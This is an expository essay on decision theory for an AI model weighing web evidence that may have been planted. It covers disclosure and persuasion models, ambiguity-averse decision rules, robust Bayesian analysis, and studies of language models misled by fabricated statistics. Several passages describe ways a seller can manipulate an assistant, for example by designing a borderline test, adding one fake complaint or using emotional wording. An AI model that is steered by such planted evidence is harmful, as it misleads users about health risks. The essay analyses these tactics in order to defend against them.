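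An assistant on the open web has to work out for itself which pages are related. Software can find reprints by comparing their text, but Metales and colleagues found that this method missed every copy that a language model had reworded. A test based on the names in each article caught most of those, but detecting sources that coordinate a lie without copying each other remains an unsolved problem. Asking several assistants may not help much either. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that three AI agents that share a model family or search the same documents may provide much less independent information than three independent agents would.

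### What a seller leaves out

In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) analysed a salesman who can withhold facts about a product but cannot misreport them. If the buyer can tell when something is missing, the salesman ends up disclosing everything. A salesman with the best possible results will show them, so buyers infer that those who stay silent have something worse. Those with the next-best results then gain by showing theirs, and this repeats until buyers assume that a silent salesman has the worst results. Milgrom calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism".

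In the supplement case, suppose the seller commissions an honest trial with the same 90% accuracy as an honest review. If the assistant knows the trial took place but can't find the result, it should assume the verdict was "harmful". The probability of harm is then 69%, and the assistant should advise against the supplement. If there is only a 50% chance that the seller ran a trial, the seller's silence raises the probability of harm from 20% to 30%, and referral is best. At a 10% chance, silence raises it only to 21%. Extreme scepticism is therefore reasonable only if the assistant has good reason to expect the missing evidence, such as a public register of trials. Milgrom notes that his main result depends on buyers being able to detect concealment.

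He also considers a buyer who has time for only a few facts. The salesman then shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those shown. How much a selected sample is worth depends on how many results the seller could choose from. Suppose the seller publishes three honest trials that all found the supplement safe:

| Trials the seller ran | Probability of harm |
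|---|---|
| 3 | 0.03% |
| 10 | 1.7% |
| 30 | 12.8% |

The published evidence is identical in all three rows. An assistant that ignores how many trials the seller ran makes the same mistake as the policy makers in the simulation by Weatherall and colleagues.

### A seller who designs the test

Even full disclosure doesn't stop a seller from choosing a convenient test. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor facing a judge who convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Only 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate but must report the outcome honestly. The best design for the prosecutor incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. An incriminated defendant is then exactly 50% likely to be guilty, so the judge convicts 60 of the 100, despite knowing how the investigation works and reasoning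 correctly.

A supplement seller could do something similar. Of 600 supplements, 480 are safe and 120 are harmful. The seller designs a test that all the safe ones pass, along with 20 of the harmful ones. Exactly 4% of the supplements that pass are harmful, which is just low enough for the assistant to recommend them. The test still helps the user by exposing the other 100 harmful supplements. But the seller has made it only just accurate enough to get the recommendation, so even a small error in the assistant's losses or probabilities could make recommending the wrong choice.

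This is a reason to set a stricter threshold in advance. If the assistant were known to recommend only when the probability of harm was at most 1%, the seller would need a test that let through about 5 of the 120 harmful supplements instead of 20. But the assistant would then have to refuse some products that it should recommend on the evidence in front of it.

The seller may also be able to overrule an unwelcome result. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) models a sender who publicly designs a report that is honest only with a known probability, which plays the same role as *h*. Otherwise, the sender secretly chooses the message. With the numbers in the supplement case, if *h* is below 0.83, no single test could justify a recommendation, however accurate, because the seller would change too many bad results to good ones.

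A report's recipient can benefit when its source is less credible. In an example from Lipnowski and colleagues, a firm uses a central bank's report to decide how much to invest. If the bank is fully credible, the government designs a vague report that leaves the firm no better off than it would be without one. If the bank's credibility falls to two thirds, the government has to commission a fully revealing report to be believed, and the firm's average profit rises from 1/4 to 1/3. Slightly below two thirds, the government can no longer persuade the firm, and average profit falls back to 1/4. A sceptical assistant might therefore improve the evidence that sellers provide, but a little more scepticism could leave sellers with no reason to provide any.

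### Where does the value of *h* come from?

All these results assume that the assistant knows *h*, at least roughly. In the basic case, it should recommend the supplement if *h* is 0.95 but refer the user if *h* is 0.9, and nobody can estimate the honesty of an unfamiliar web page that precisely. The tests of real assistants don't provide a value for *h* either, because they counted risky links rather than planted reviews.

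An assistant could estimate *h* from the page, but an adversary controls how the page looks. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave six models a discussion in which four sources disagreed. One source backed its estimate with statistics that were impossible for the study it described, such as a margin of error far too narrow for 2,400 people. The impossible statistics increased that source's influence about 74% as much as valid ones did. Yet when the models reviewed the margin-of-error claim on its own, they identified the flaw at least 95% of the time.

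Instructions to check the statistics also made some models more suspicious of valid sources, which Pradhan and Goley describe as blanket scepticism. The results for the two strongest Claude models are a little more encouraging. On a scale where 1 means following the source completely, a checklist that named the exact flaws reduced the weight Claude Opus 4.5 gave the impossible statistics by 0.39 and the valid ones by 0.18. A real assistant would not know in advance which flaws to list.

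A source's motive is harder to fake than its writing style. *Under the Influence* (2026) reviews research finding that a Bayesian model that includes an adviser's incentives best describes how people decide how much advice to accept. An assistant could give a lower *h* to a review on a site that sells the supplement. This would not help with an anonymous forum post, because the author's motives are unknown.

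The adversary can also adapt to the assistant's model. In the supplement case, the model assumes that planted reviews always say "safe", so under the model a single complaint proves that one seller did not write them all. If four reviews say "safe" and one says "harmful", the model puts the probability of harm at 0.03%, compared with 3.8% for five "safe" reviews. A seller who knows this will add one fake complaint. The true probability of harm is then still 20%, but the assistant recommends the supplement with far more confidence than before. Noor and Yang's theorem does not protect against this, because it assumes that the alternative process stays the same across the range of evidence the source might present.

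A model that leaves out a possible failure can be wrong by an enormous factor. Gunn and colleagues illustrate this with a standard computer test for prime numbers, which cryptography relies on. Engineers repeat the test until the calculated chance of accepting a bad number is 2<sup>−128</sup>. But the chance that a random memory error will make the program accept every number is much larger, about 2.6 in ten trillion over a month. The real risk is more than 2<sup>80</sup> times the calculated one, and repeating the test doesn't reduce it. An assistant that overlooks a method of manipulation can underestimate its risk in the same way.

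### Giving *h* a distribution of its own

A Bayesian can reply that the assistant can treat uncertainty about *h* like any other uncertainty, by assigning probabilities to the possible values and averaging over them. The same method covers several theories of how sellers behave, including one in which they add fake complaints. Noor and Yang show that someone who entertains many such theories updates as if there were a single alternative, their probability-weighted average.

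For a single review, uncertainty about *h* changes nothing except that the average value of *h* replaces the known one. If *h* is equally likely to be 0.8 or 1, the probability of harm is 5.0%, the same as if *h* were known to be 0.9. With several reviews, how *h* is distributed around its average matters a great deal. Five "safe" reviews leave a 0.01% probability of harm if *h* is known to be 0.9 for each of them separately. They leave 3.8% if there is a 90% chance that *h* is 1 for all of them and a 10% chance that it is 0. The average *h* is the same, but in the second case either all five reviews can be trusted or none can. An assistant that stores only an average trust score for each type of site would miss this difference.

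A distribution also lets the assistant learn. Suppose it starts by treating every value of *h* between 0 and 1 as equally likely for a site, and someone then investigates the site's reviews one by one. The average *h* would pass 0.94 after 16 honest reviews in a row. The investigation would have to establish who wrote the reviews, because accuracy is a poor guide to honesty here. Four supplements in five are safe, so planted reviews that call every supplement safe are right 80% of the time, compared with 90% for honest ones. A fraudster can also acquire a good record by buying an expired domain.

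The reply keeps the reasoning consistent, but the difficult judgement is now which distribution to use. Two careful analysts could reasonably settle on averages of 0.9 and 0.95, and their assistants would give the same user different advice. An assistant with no good reason to prefer either figure could keep the whole range, but it would then need a rule for choosing an action when different probabilities in that range favour different actions.

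## What do ambiguity-averse rules advise, and when does the advice differ?

Suppose the assistant knows only that *h*, the probability that the "safe" review is honest, is between 0.5 and 1. The expected-utility rule needs a distribution over that range to compare actions. Other rules either don't need one or use it differently. If the assistant must either recommend the supplement or advise against it, the rules give different answers. If it can also refer the user to a pharmacist, they all lead to referral.

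### Bets that fit no single probability

Economists distinguish *risk*, where people know the probabilities, from *ambiguity*, where they are unsure which probabilities are right. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Daniel Ellsberg argued that many reasonable people treat the two differently. He imagined two urns, both holding 100 balls, each red or black. One urn holds 50 of each colour, and the other holds an unknown mixture. You win $100 if you draw the colour you bet on.

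Most of the people Ellsberg asked did not care which colour they bet on, but for either colour they preferred the urn known to be half red and half black. No probability of drawing red from the unknown urn can explain this. If it is below 50%, the unknown urn is better for a bet on black, and if it is above 50%, that urn is better for a bet on red.

His second example uses one urn with 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in unknown proportion.

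| Bet | Wins $100 on | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| I | Red | 1/3 |
| II | Black | Between 0 and 2/3 |
| III | Red or yellow | Between 1/3 and 1 |
| IV | Black or yellow | 2/3 |

People often prefer bet I to bet II and bet IV to bet III. The first choice implies that red is more likely than black. The second implies that black or yellow is more likely than red or yellow, and therefore that black is more likely than red. These choices also break Savage's sure-thing principle. If the ball is yellow, I and II pay the same, as do III and IV, so the yellow balls should not affect either choice.

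Ellsberg relied mostly on informal questioning, but he found that several people who accepted Savage's conditions, including Savage himself, kept these choices after thinking them over.

Ellsberg explained the choices by proposing that people care about how good their information is, as well as which outcome it favours. Information can be scarce, unreliable or contradictory, and he listed an unfamiliar opponent's tactics among the things likely to seem ambiguous. He also noted that a subject may wonder whether the experimenter has rigged the urn. That suspicion alone does not explain why people avoid both colours, because someone who thinks the urn contains too few red balls should be willing to bet on black. Avoiding both would make sense if the experimenter could change the balls after hearing the bet.

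### Judging each action by its worst case

The best-known rule that allows Ellsberg's choices comes from Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1989. They replace the single probability distribution with a set of distributions, *C*. The value of an action *f* is its lowest expected utility over the set:

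V(*f*) = min over *P* in *C* of E<sub>P</sub>[*u*(*f*)]

Here *u* measures how good an outcome is. The maxmin rule picks the action with the highest V. With losses instead of utilities, it picks the action whose worst expected loss is smallest.

This rule explains the choices in the second urn. At worst, a bet on red wins a third of the time and a bet on black never wins, so the rule ranks I above II. At worst, a bet on "black or yellow" wins two thirds of the time and a bet on "red or yellow" wins one third, so it ranks IV above III. Ellsberg had already pointed out that an older worst-case rule, based only on payoffs, can't explain these choices because every bet pays $0 at worst.

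In the supplement case, the expected losses rise or fall steadily as *h* changes, so each option's worst case is at one end of the range. The highest expected loss is 1.26 for recommending, at *h* = 0.5, and 0.97 for advising against, at *h* = 1. Without referral, the maxmin rule therefore advises against the supplement.

Gilboa and Schmeidler relax a condition called *independence*. Suppose you prefer action A to action B. Independence requires you also to prefer a coin toss between A and D to a coin toss between B and D, whatever action D is. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when D has the same outcome in every state. They add a condition called *uncertainty aversion*, which requires someone indifferent between two actions to find a random mix of them at least as good as either. They prove that these two conditions, with some standard ones, are equivalent to following the maxmin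 rule for some set *C*.

Ambiguity-averse rules relax independence because mixing bets can remove ambiguity. If you toss a coin to decide which colour to bet on in the unknown urn, you have exactly a 50% chance of winning, whatever the proportion of colours in the urn.

An assistant could hedge in the same way by recommending the supplement to one randomly chosen user in 11 and advising the others against it. The expected loss per user would then be 0.91 whether the supplement was safe or harmful. That is lower than 0.97, so under the maxmin rule, this lottery is better than advising everyone against the supplement. Random medical advice would be hard to defend to the user who got the recommendation. Referral is a much better hedge because its loss is 0.4 in both states, regardless of *h*.

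A serious objection to maxmin is that it judges the two actions under different assumptions. The expected loss of 1.26 from recommending the supplement is calculated with a 50% chance that the review is honest, and the 0.97 from advising against it is calculated as if the review were certainly honest. But the advice can't affect whether the review is honest, because the seller either planted it or didn't before the user asked. Defenders of the rule can reply that advising against the supplement guarantees an expected loss of at most 0.97 for any *h* in the range, while recommending it could have an expected loss as high as 1.26.

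The theorem also doesn't specify which values of *h* an assistant should include in the range. Gilboa and Schmeidler deduce the set of distributions from a person's choices. They mention another reading, in which the set contains the distributions that are possible in a statistical problem, but then someone has to decide which ones are possible.

*Objective and Subjective Rationality* distinguishes two ways one action can be better than another, given a set of probability distributions. It is "objectively" better if its expected utility is at least as high under every distribution in the set, and "subjectively" better if its lowest expected utility across the set is at least as high. Referral is objectively better than advising against the supplement because its expected loss is lower for every *h*. Neither recommending the supplement nor advising against it is objectively better than the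 other, because which one has the lower expected loss changes at an *h* of about 0.70. The maxmin preference for advising against it is therefore only subjective, and an assistant that follows this preference should not claim that the evidence settles the question.

### Mixing the best and worst cases

A less pessimistic rule, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, also counts the best case:

score = *w* × worst expected loss + (1 − *w*) × best expected loss

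The weight *w* runs from 0 to 1, and the rule selects the action with the lowest score. At *w* = 1 this is the maxmin rule, and at *w* = 0 each action is scored by its best case. The rule keeps Gilboa and Schmeidler's weaker form of independence but drops uncertainty aversion, so it also covers people who enjoy ambiguity.

With equal weights, recommending scores 0.77 and advising against it scores 0.92, so the rule recommends. It switches to advising against when *w* rises above about 0.67. The rule favors recommending at equal weights because recommending has a very good best case, 0.27, which the maxmin rule does not use. But in that case the assistant believes the review completely, and a seller wants the assistant to give that case as much weight as possible.

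### Averaging, with extra weight on bad cases

The Hurwicz rule looks only at the ends of the range. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, propose a rule that uses the whole range and takes account of how plausible each value is. It prefers *f* to *g* if

E<sub>μ</sub>[φ(E<sub>π</sub>[*u*(*f*)])] > E<sub>μ</sub>[φ(E<sub>π</sub>[*u*(*g*)])]

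Each π is one probability distribution that the decision-maker considers relevant, and μ assigns each π a probability of being the right one. To evaluate an action, the decision-maker computes its expected utility under each π, transforms each result with the increasing function φ, and averages the transformed results using μ as the weights. If φ is a straight line, this is ordinary expected utility. If φ is concave, low expected utilities count for more, and the decision-maker is averse to ambiguity.

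Klibanoff and colleagues emphasise that this separates how ambiguous the situation seems, which the distributions and μ describe, from how much the person minds the ambiguity, which φ describes. Both can differ from person to person. The smooth model does not assume *reduction* of compound uncertainty to a single probability. An expected-utility reasoner merges doubts about *h* with doubts about the supplement into one probability of harm, which is why only the average *h* mattered for a single review. In the smooth model, the spread of *h* around its average matters too.

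Suppose that after reading the review the assistant considers *h* = 0.5 and *h* = 1 equally likely. Working with losses, it can penalise bad cases by squaring or cubing each expected loss before averaging:

| What the assistant averages | Recommend | Advise against | Lower average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected losses | 0.767 | 0.923 | Recommend |
| Their squares | 0.836 | 0.855 | Recommend |
| Their cubes | 1.020 | 0.794 | Advise against |

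The advice changes at an exponent of about 2.1. As the exponent grows, the largest expected loss dominates the average, and the rule approaches maxmin.

No fact about supplements determines the right exponent. The choice of zero on the loss scale also matters, though it doesn't affect what expected utility advises. Suppose the user suffers an extra loss of 1 that no advice can prevent. The average of the cubes becomes 6.83 for recommending and 7.13 for advising against, so the cubed rule switches to recommending. An exponential function would avoid this problem, but its advice would change if someone multiplied all the losses by ten. Developers who use a smooth rule therefore have to set the loss scale and the degree of aversion together.

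### Comparing each action with what might have been better

Minimax regret also uses a set of distributions, but it rests on a different motive. The regret of an action at a given *h* is its expected loss minus the expected loss of the best available action at that *h*:

largest regret of *a* = max over *h* of [L(*a*, *h*) − min over *b* of L(*b*, *h*)]

L(*a*, *h*) is the expected loss of action *a* after the review, and *b* ranges over the available actions. The rule picks the action whose largest regret is smallest. The aim is to do nearly as well as someone who knew *h*, whatever *h* turns out to be.

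If *h* is 0.5, recommending the supplement gives a loss of 1.26 and advising against it gives 0.87, so recommending has a regret of 0.39. If *h* is 1, advising against gives a loss of 0.97 and recommending gives 0.27, so advising against has a regret of 0.70. Minimax regret therefore favors recommending the supplement, the opposite of the maxmin advice. Maxmin advises against it because the loss from recommending at *h* = 0.5 is so large, but most of that loss would have occurred with either choice.

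Minimax regret does not explain the choices people usually make in Ellsberg's urn problems. The probability of winning a bet on red could be as much as 1/3 below that of a bet on black, or as much as 1/3 above it, so the rule is indifferent between them. Ellsberg noted that people who minimise regret never violate the sure-thing principle. They can, however, violate the requirement to rank all actions in one consistent order, because regret depends on which other actions are available.

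For example, suppose the assistant can't refer the user but has a third option: advising against the supplement and also reporting the seller to a regulator. This option has a loss of 1.2 if the supplement is safe and a gain of 5 if it is harmful, because the report protects other people. The largest regrets become 0.85 for recommending, 0.70 for advising against and 0.76 for reporting. The assistant now advises against the supplement instead of recommending it, only because reporting was available, even though it doesn't choose to report.

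This violates *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, which says that adding an option nobody chooses should not change the choice. In Stoye (2011), *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, such violations are the behavioural sign that a decision-maker perceives ambiguity. They are awkward for a deployed assistant because its advice about a supplement could depend on which tools its developers had connected.

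### Where the rules agree

Adding referral, with its loss of 0.4, removes the disagreement. In this table, the expected-utility rule treats every *h* between 0.5 and 1 as equally likely before the review. Lower scores are better, but scores are comparable only within a row.

| Rule | Recommend | Advise against | Refer | Choice without referral | Choice with referral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, uniform belief | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.40 | Recommend | Refer |
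| Maxmin | 1.26 | 0.97 | 0.40 | Advise against | Refer |
| Hurwicz, *w* = 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.40 | Recommend | Refer |
| Smooth, squared losses | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.16 | Recommend | Refer |
| Smooth, cubed losses | 1.02 | 0.79 | 0.06 | Advise against | Refer |
| Minimax regret, without referral | 0.39 | 0.70 | – | Recommend | – |
| Minimax regret, with referral | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.13 | – | Refer |

Minimax regret needs two rows because adding referral changes the best action against which regret is measured. At *h* = 0.5 the best action is now referral, so the regret from recommending rises from 0.39 to 0.86. Referral's largest regret is 0.13, at *h* = 1, where it is only slightly worse than recommending. The rules agree as long as the loss from referral is below about 0.77.

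The agreement also depends on how wide the range is. Suppose the top of the range stays at 1 and the assistant learns enough to raise the bottom. The next table shows how high the bottom has to be before each rule recommends the supplement.

| Rule | Lowest *h* must exceed, without referral | Lowest *h* must exceed, with referral |
|---|---|---|
| Maxmin | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| Expected utility, uniform belief | 0.40 | 0.89 |
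| Minimax regret | 0.32 | 0.88 |

The choice of rule matters over a wide range of evidence if the assistant can't refer the user. When it can, these three rules disagree only if the lowest plausible *h* is between 0.88 and 0.94. For example, if *h* could be anywhere from 0.9 to 1, the assistant refers the user under maxmin but recommends the supplement under the other two rules. For most unfamiliar web pages, an assistant that can easily refer users would gain more from checking who wrote the page than from a better theory of ambiguity.

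The table also shows that rules for handling ambiguity are not always more cautious than expected utility. Minimax regret recommends the supplement on weaker evidence than the uniform belief requires, because it counts the missed benefit of a safe supplement as well as the danger of a harmful one.

### Learning from evidence of unknown quality

The lowest value of *h* in the set matters most when it is zero, which happens when the assistant can't rule out that a seller wrote every review it has found. The worst expected loss of recommending then stays at 2.0 however many "safe" reviews there are, so no number of them would lead a maxmin assistant to recommend. This protects users from fake reviews, but it also makes honest ones useless, even in large numbers.

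Che, Li and Luo (2026), in *Learning Against Nature*, study this problem in a simple model. A learner starts 50% sure that a statement is true and then receives signals for or against it. Each signal has the same probability of being correct, but the learner knows only that this probability is between 50% and 100%. A maxmin learner prepares for the worst case, 50%, in which the signals are pure noise, so it ignores them.

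Che and colleagues use minimax regret instead. They measure regret as the squared gap between the learner's belief and the belief of someone who knows the signal's quality. After one favourable signal, that person would be 100% sure if the signal was perfect and 50% sure if it was noise. Minimax regret therefore raises the learner's belief from 50% to 75%, which is 25 percentage points from both, because any other belief would be further from one of the two.

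A second favourable signal adds little. The learner's belief rises only to about 79%, because noise produces two matching signals half the time.

When the number of signals, *n*, is large, the adversary, which Che and colleagues call Nature, does the most harm by mixing pure noise with barely informative signals, whose quality is about 1/2 + 0.8/√*n*. That is 58% for 100 signals and 50.8% for 10,000. Mixing noise with perfect signals would do less harm, because a large sample would soon show which kind it was. As *n* grows, the barely informative signals get weaker just fast enough to cancel the benefit of having more of them, so the learner's regret never falls to zero, even with unlimited data.

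This protection slows learning when no adversary exists. Suppose the signals have a fixed quality above 50%. If a learner knows the quality, its expected squared error shrinks at least as fast as e<sup>−*an*</sup>, where *a* is a positive constant that depends on the quality. The robust learner also reaches the truth eventually, but its error shrinks like e<sup>−*b*√*n*</sup>, where *b* is another positive constant. To double the exponent, the informed learner needs at most about twice as many signals, while the robust learner needs four times as many. Che and colleagues call this gap the "price of robustness". In large samples, the robust learner almost always trusts the data less than it should.

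In small samples, the robust learner can instead be overconfident. If a single signal is right only 60% of the time, the correct belief is 60%, but the robust learner moves to 75%. That is worrying when the signal is one unfamiliar web page.

Two assumptions limit how well the model applies to planted evidence. It assumes that signals can be useless but never systematically misleading, and that they are independent of one another given their quality. A seller who writes every review and calls every supplement safe violates the independence assumption, and also the model's symmetry, because harmful supplements never get a bad review.

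Che and colleagues also have the learner choose a rule for interpreting every possible set of signals before it sees any of them, and they score its beliefs across many possible decisions. Minimax regret can behave quite differently when regret is calculated for one decision after the reviews arrive. If *h* could be zero and referral isn't available, recommending the supplement has a possible regret of 1.2, while advising against it has a regret of at most 1. This version of minimax regret would therefore never recommend the supplement either, however many "safe" reviews appeared.

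### How language models and people treat ambiguity

An assistant may also have an attitude to ambiguity that nobody deliberately gave it. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) offered several open-weight language models a version of Ellsberg's first choice in *Sparks of Rationality*. One urn held 25 red and 25 black balls, and the other held 50 red and black balls in an unspecified ratio. Drawing red won the same prize from either urn, and the researchers varied the size of the prize.

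Most of the models chose the known urn nearly every time, which Tak and colleagues describe as far stronger ambiguity aversion than people typically show. One version of Olmo3-7B mostly followed the order in which the options appeared, which made it seem indifferent to ambiguity. When the researchers stated all the probabilities and let the small model Qwen3-4B reason before answering, it came close to maximising expected winnings, so its avoidance of the unknown urn doesn't look like a general dislike of gambling.

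The near-ceiling rate is weaker evidence of ambiguity aversion than it appears. A model with only a slight aversion would still choose the known urn every time, because it gives up nothing by doing so. To measure the strength of the aversion, the researchers would have had to lower the known urn's payout until the models switched. Their example also offers a prize only for red. A model that estimated fewer red balls in the unknown urn would choose the known one even without ambiguity aversion, and only a matching bet on black could rule out that explanation.

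The preference was also unstable. Tak and colleagues made models act sad by prompting them or by altering their internal activity. In Qwen3-4B, the prompt slightly increased the preference for the known urn, while the internal change reduced it. The researchers did not test web pages, but if emotional wording on a page had a similar effect, a seller could make an assistant more or less cautious without changing the evidence.

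Little comparable evidence exists for larger commercial models. In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, Helzner (2026) had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose between Ellsberg-style urns and measured how closely their choices tracked expected utility. He states that this method cannot test for ambiguity aversion because it assumes that the model has a single set of probabilities.

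People vary more than the models did. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which 154 people repeatedly divided a budget among three assets, each of which paid out in one of three possible states. One state had a known probability of 1/3, and the other two had unknown probabilities that added up to 2/3. Participants could avoid ambiguity by buying equal amounts of the two uncertain assets, but this was costly when one was much cheaper than the other. Their choices therefore showed how strongly they felt about ambiguity, as well as which option they preferred.

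On average, participants were only mildly averse to ambiguity. The Hurwicz weight on the worst case that best fit their choices was just above 0.5, the value at which the rule matched expected utility in this experiment. A Hurwicz-type rule better explained the choices of 43% of participants, while 45% were closer to acting on one fixed set of probabilities. In the supplement case without referral, an assistant using a weight just above 0.5 would recommend the supplement, whereas a maxmin assistant would advise against it.

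These attitudes affect advice only if the assistant detects that its evidence is ambiguous. The prompt in the urn experiment states that the ratio is unspecified, but a planted review comes with no such warning. In Shah and Ozgur's experiment, models told to expect fabrications still gave confident answers based on a false article. Those were different models on a different task, but the contrast suggests that a model can avoid ambiguous bets almost every time and still treat a dishonest page as accurate.

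## What does robust Bayesian analysis advise when the answer depends on the assumptions?

Maxmin and minimax regret use a set of plausible probabilities to pick an action. Robust Bayesian analysis first tests whether the differences between those probabilities change which action is best. The assistant finds the best action under its best single model, then repeats the calculation with slightly different models. In the supplement case, if the model is moderately wrong, recommending the supplement usually remains better than advising against it, but referral can become better than both.

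### One model and its neighbours

In *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis*, Berger defines the method as "the study of the sensitivity of Bayesian answers to uncertain inputs". The inputs are the prior and the likelihood, and nobody can state either exactly. In *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions*, Watson and Holmes (2014) point out that even Savage, whose conditions imply one exact distribution, wrote of an "aura of vagueness" around many personal probabilities.

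Robust Bayesian analysis applies Bayes' rule to a neighbourhood of models around the original one. Each combination of a prior and a likelihood from the neighbourhood gives a posterior, so the result is a range of probabilities. If the same action is best across the whole range, the vagueness of the inputs doesn't affect the advice.

Robust Bayesian analysis tests a recommendation, whereas Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin rule is a theory of preference, in which the set of distributions can be whatever explains a person's choices. Pericchi (1998), in *Sets of Prior Probabilities and Bayesian Robustness*, makes a related distinction between two ways of reading a set of priors. The robust Bayesian reading requires each prior to be reasonable on its own, while in the other reading only the features of the whole set matter, particularly its extremes. An analyst using the first reading can therefore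 remove a prior by arguing that no informed person would hold it. A range of 2% to 6% also doesn't commit the analyst to acting as if 6% were true.

### How far can the probability of harm move?

The most common neighbourhood is the contamination class, which the statistician Peter Huber studied in 1973. Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, write it as

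π = (1 − ε)π<sub>0</sub> + ε*q*

Here π<sub>0</sub> is the prior the analyst wrote down, *q* is some other distribution, and ε is the amount of error the analyst considers possible.

Al-Labadi and Evans (2015), in *Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures*, restate Huber's exact bounds on the posterior. When there are only two states and *q* can be anything, the bounds on the probability of harm are

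highest = (*p* + *k* × *r*<sub>harmful</sub>) / (1 + *k* × *r*<sub>harmful</sub>)

lowest = *p* / (1 + *k* × *r*<sub>safe</sub>)

In these formulas, *p* is the original posterior probability of harm and *k* is ε/(1 − ε). Each *r* is the factor by which the review multiplies the prior probability of the state in its subscript. In the supplement case, *p* is 0.027, *r*<sub>harmful</sub> is 0.1/0.74 = 0.135 and *r*<sub>safe</sub> is 0.9/0.74 = 1.216. With ε at 10%, the posterior probability of harm lies between 2.4% and 4.1%. Letting the prior probability of harm vary between 18% and 28% gives the same range.

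The analyst can contaminate the source's likelihood in the same way. With probability 1 − ε the reviewer behaves as the model assumes, and with probability ε the verdict comes from an arbitrary distribution, which may depend on the truth. If the contamination represents dishonesty, ε is 1 − *h*, but the analyst no longer has to assume that a dishonest reviewer always says "safe". At 10%, the probability of a "safe" verdict is between 0.09 and 0.19 for a harmful supplement and between 0.81 and 0.91 for a safe one. Bayes' rule then gives

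highest = (0.2 × 0.19) / (0.2 × 0.19 + 0.8 × 0.81) = 5.5%

lowest = (0.2 × 0.09) / (0.2 × 0.09 + 0.8 × 0.91) = 2.4%

The upper bound requires a dishonest reviewer who always states the opposite of the truth. A seller has no reason to call a safe product harmful, so an analyst who worries only about sellers can exclude this reviewer. The highest probability of harm is then the 5.0% already found for *h* = 0.9.

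| What may be wrong by 10% | Probability of harm | Expected loss of recommending |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.7% | 0.27 |
| The prior | 2.4%–4.1% | 0.24–0.41 |
| The source, if liars ignore the truth | 2.7%–5.0% | 0.27–0.50 |
| The source, however liars behave | 2.4%–5.5% | 0.24–0.55 |
| Both the prior and the source | 2.1%–8.4% | 0.21–0.84 |

All these ranges stay below 9.1%, where advising against the supplement starts to beat recommending it. The four ranges with contamination straddle 4%, where referral starts to beat recommending it.

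Errors in the model of the source (the likelihood) are harder to fix than errors in the prior. Jewson (2026) explains in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* that the prior's influence fades as data accumulate, while more data generally cannot correct a wrong likelihood. Yet he notes that formal sensitivity analyses of the likelihood are rare. If an assistant starts with a poor guess about supplements, reading many reviews can correct it, but more reviews generally won't correct a wrong assumption about who writes them.

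The calculations above also assume that dishonest reviews are equally common for safe and harmful products. *Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing Under Contaminated Likelihoods* (2014) covers a more general problem where the contaminated share is unknown and can differ between the two hypotheses. This matters for supplements because the seller of a harmful one has more to lose from honest reviews. Suppose sellers plant 10% of all reviews, but only for harmful supplements. Half of the harmful supplements then have a planted review, and the probability of harm after a "safe" verdict is 13%. Advising against the supplement would then be better than recommending it, which is not the case for any range in the table.

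### From a range to advice

If one action is best throughout the range, the assistant can recommend it plainly, even without knowing the exact probability. In the supplement case without referral, it could recommend the supplement if it accepted any of the ranges in the table.

When referral is available, the advice depends on whether the review is honest. The assistant should say so and look for evidence that would settle the question, such as who wrote the review and who paid for it. If it still can't tell whether the review is honest, it should refer the user to a pharmacist.

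A second "safe" review would also help. If each review has its own 10% contamination, the highest probability of harm falls to 1.4%. If one person may have written both, it falls only to 3.6%. Recommending is best in both cases, but only narrowly in the second.

After a "harmful" verdict, the best advice depends on a different assumption, the one about the source. Contaminating the prior by 10% puts the probability of harm between 66% and 78%, and advising against the supplement is best throughout that range. The range is wider than it was for a "safe" verdict because the evidence now contradicts the prior. Al-Labadi and Evans analyse this connection in general. Contaminating the source by 10% gives a range of 52% to 72%, which includes the 60% threshold between referral and advising against the supplement. The low end applies only if someone plants complaints about safe products. The assistant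 should therefore consider whether a competitor could have written the review, but it can rule out recommending the supplement either way.

*Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) applies a similar test to language models. The researchers fine-tuned a model several times and treated the versions as a set of probability distributions. The system commits to one answer only if no distribution favours another, and otherwise presents all the answers that remain possible. On CoQA, a collection of questions about short passages, it committed to an answer in 31–48% of cases with normal context and 4–8% with corrupted context. A fluent lie is a harder test because it could move every version towards the same wrong answer, and the system would then commit to it.

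### Adding a tie-breaker

When the range straddles a threshold and no further evidence is available, robust Bayesian analysis needs an extra rule to choose an action. *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2024) notes that several such rules exist and that they don't always agree.

The best-known rule is Gamma-minimax, named after Γ, the letter statisticians use for the set of distributions. It applies the maxmin rule to Γ, although a plan made before the review arrives can differ from a choice made afterwards. According to *Gamma-Minimax Wavelet Shrinkage with Three-Point Priors* (2022), Herbert Robbins proposed it in 1951 as a compromise between Bayesian and worst-case reasoning. It is the same as the expected-utility rule when Γ contains one distribution, and it depends only on the worst possible state when Γ contains every distribution.

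Gamma-minimax, which selects the action with the lowest worst-case expected loss, favors referral in both cases. Referral has a worst-case expected loss of 0.40. Recommending has one of 0.55 with 10% contamination of the source, but only 0.41 with 10% contamination of the prior.

The regret version of Gamma-minimax narrowly favours recommending when the source is contaminated, because recommending could turn out 0.15 worse than referral, while referral could turn out 0.16 worse. The rule "the worst case decides" is therefore not enough on its own to determine what an assistant should advise.

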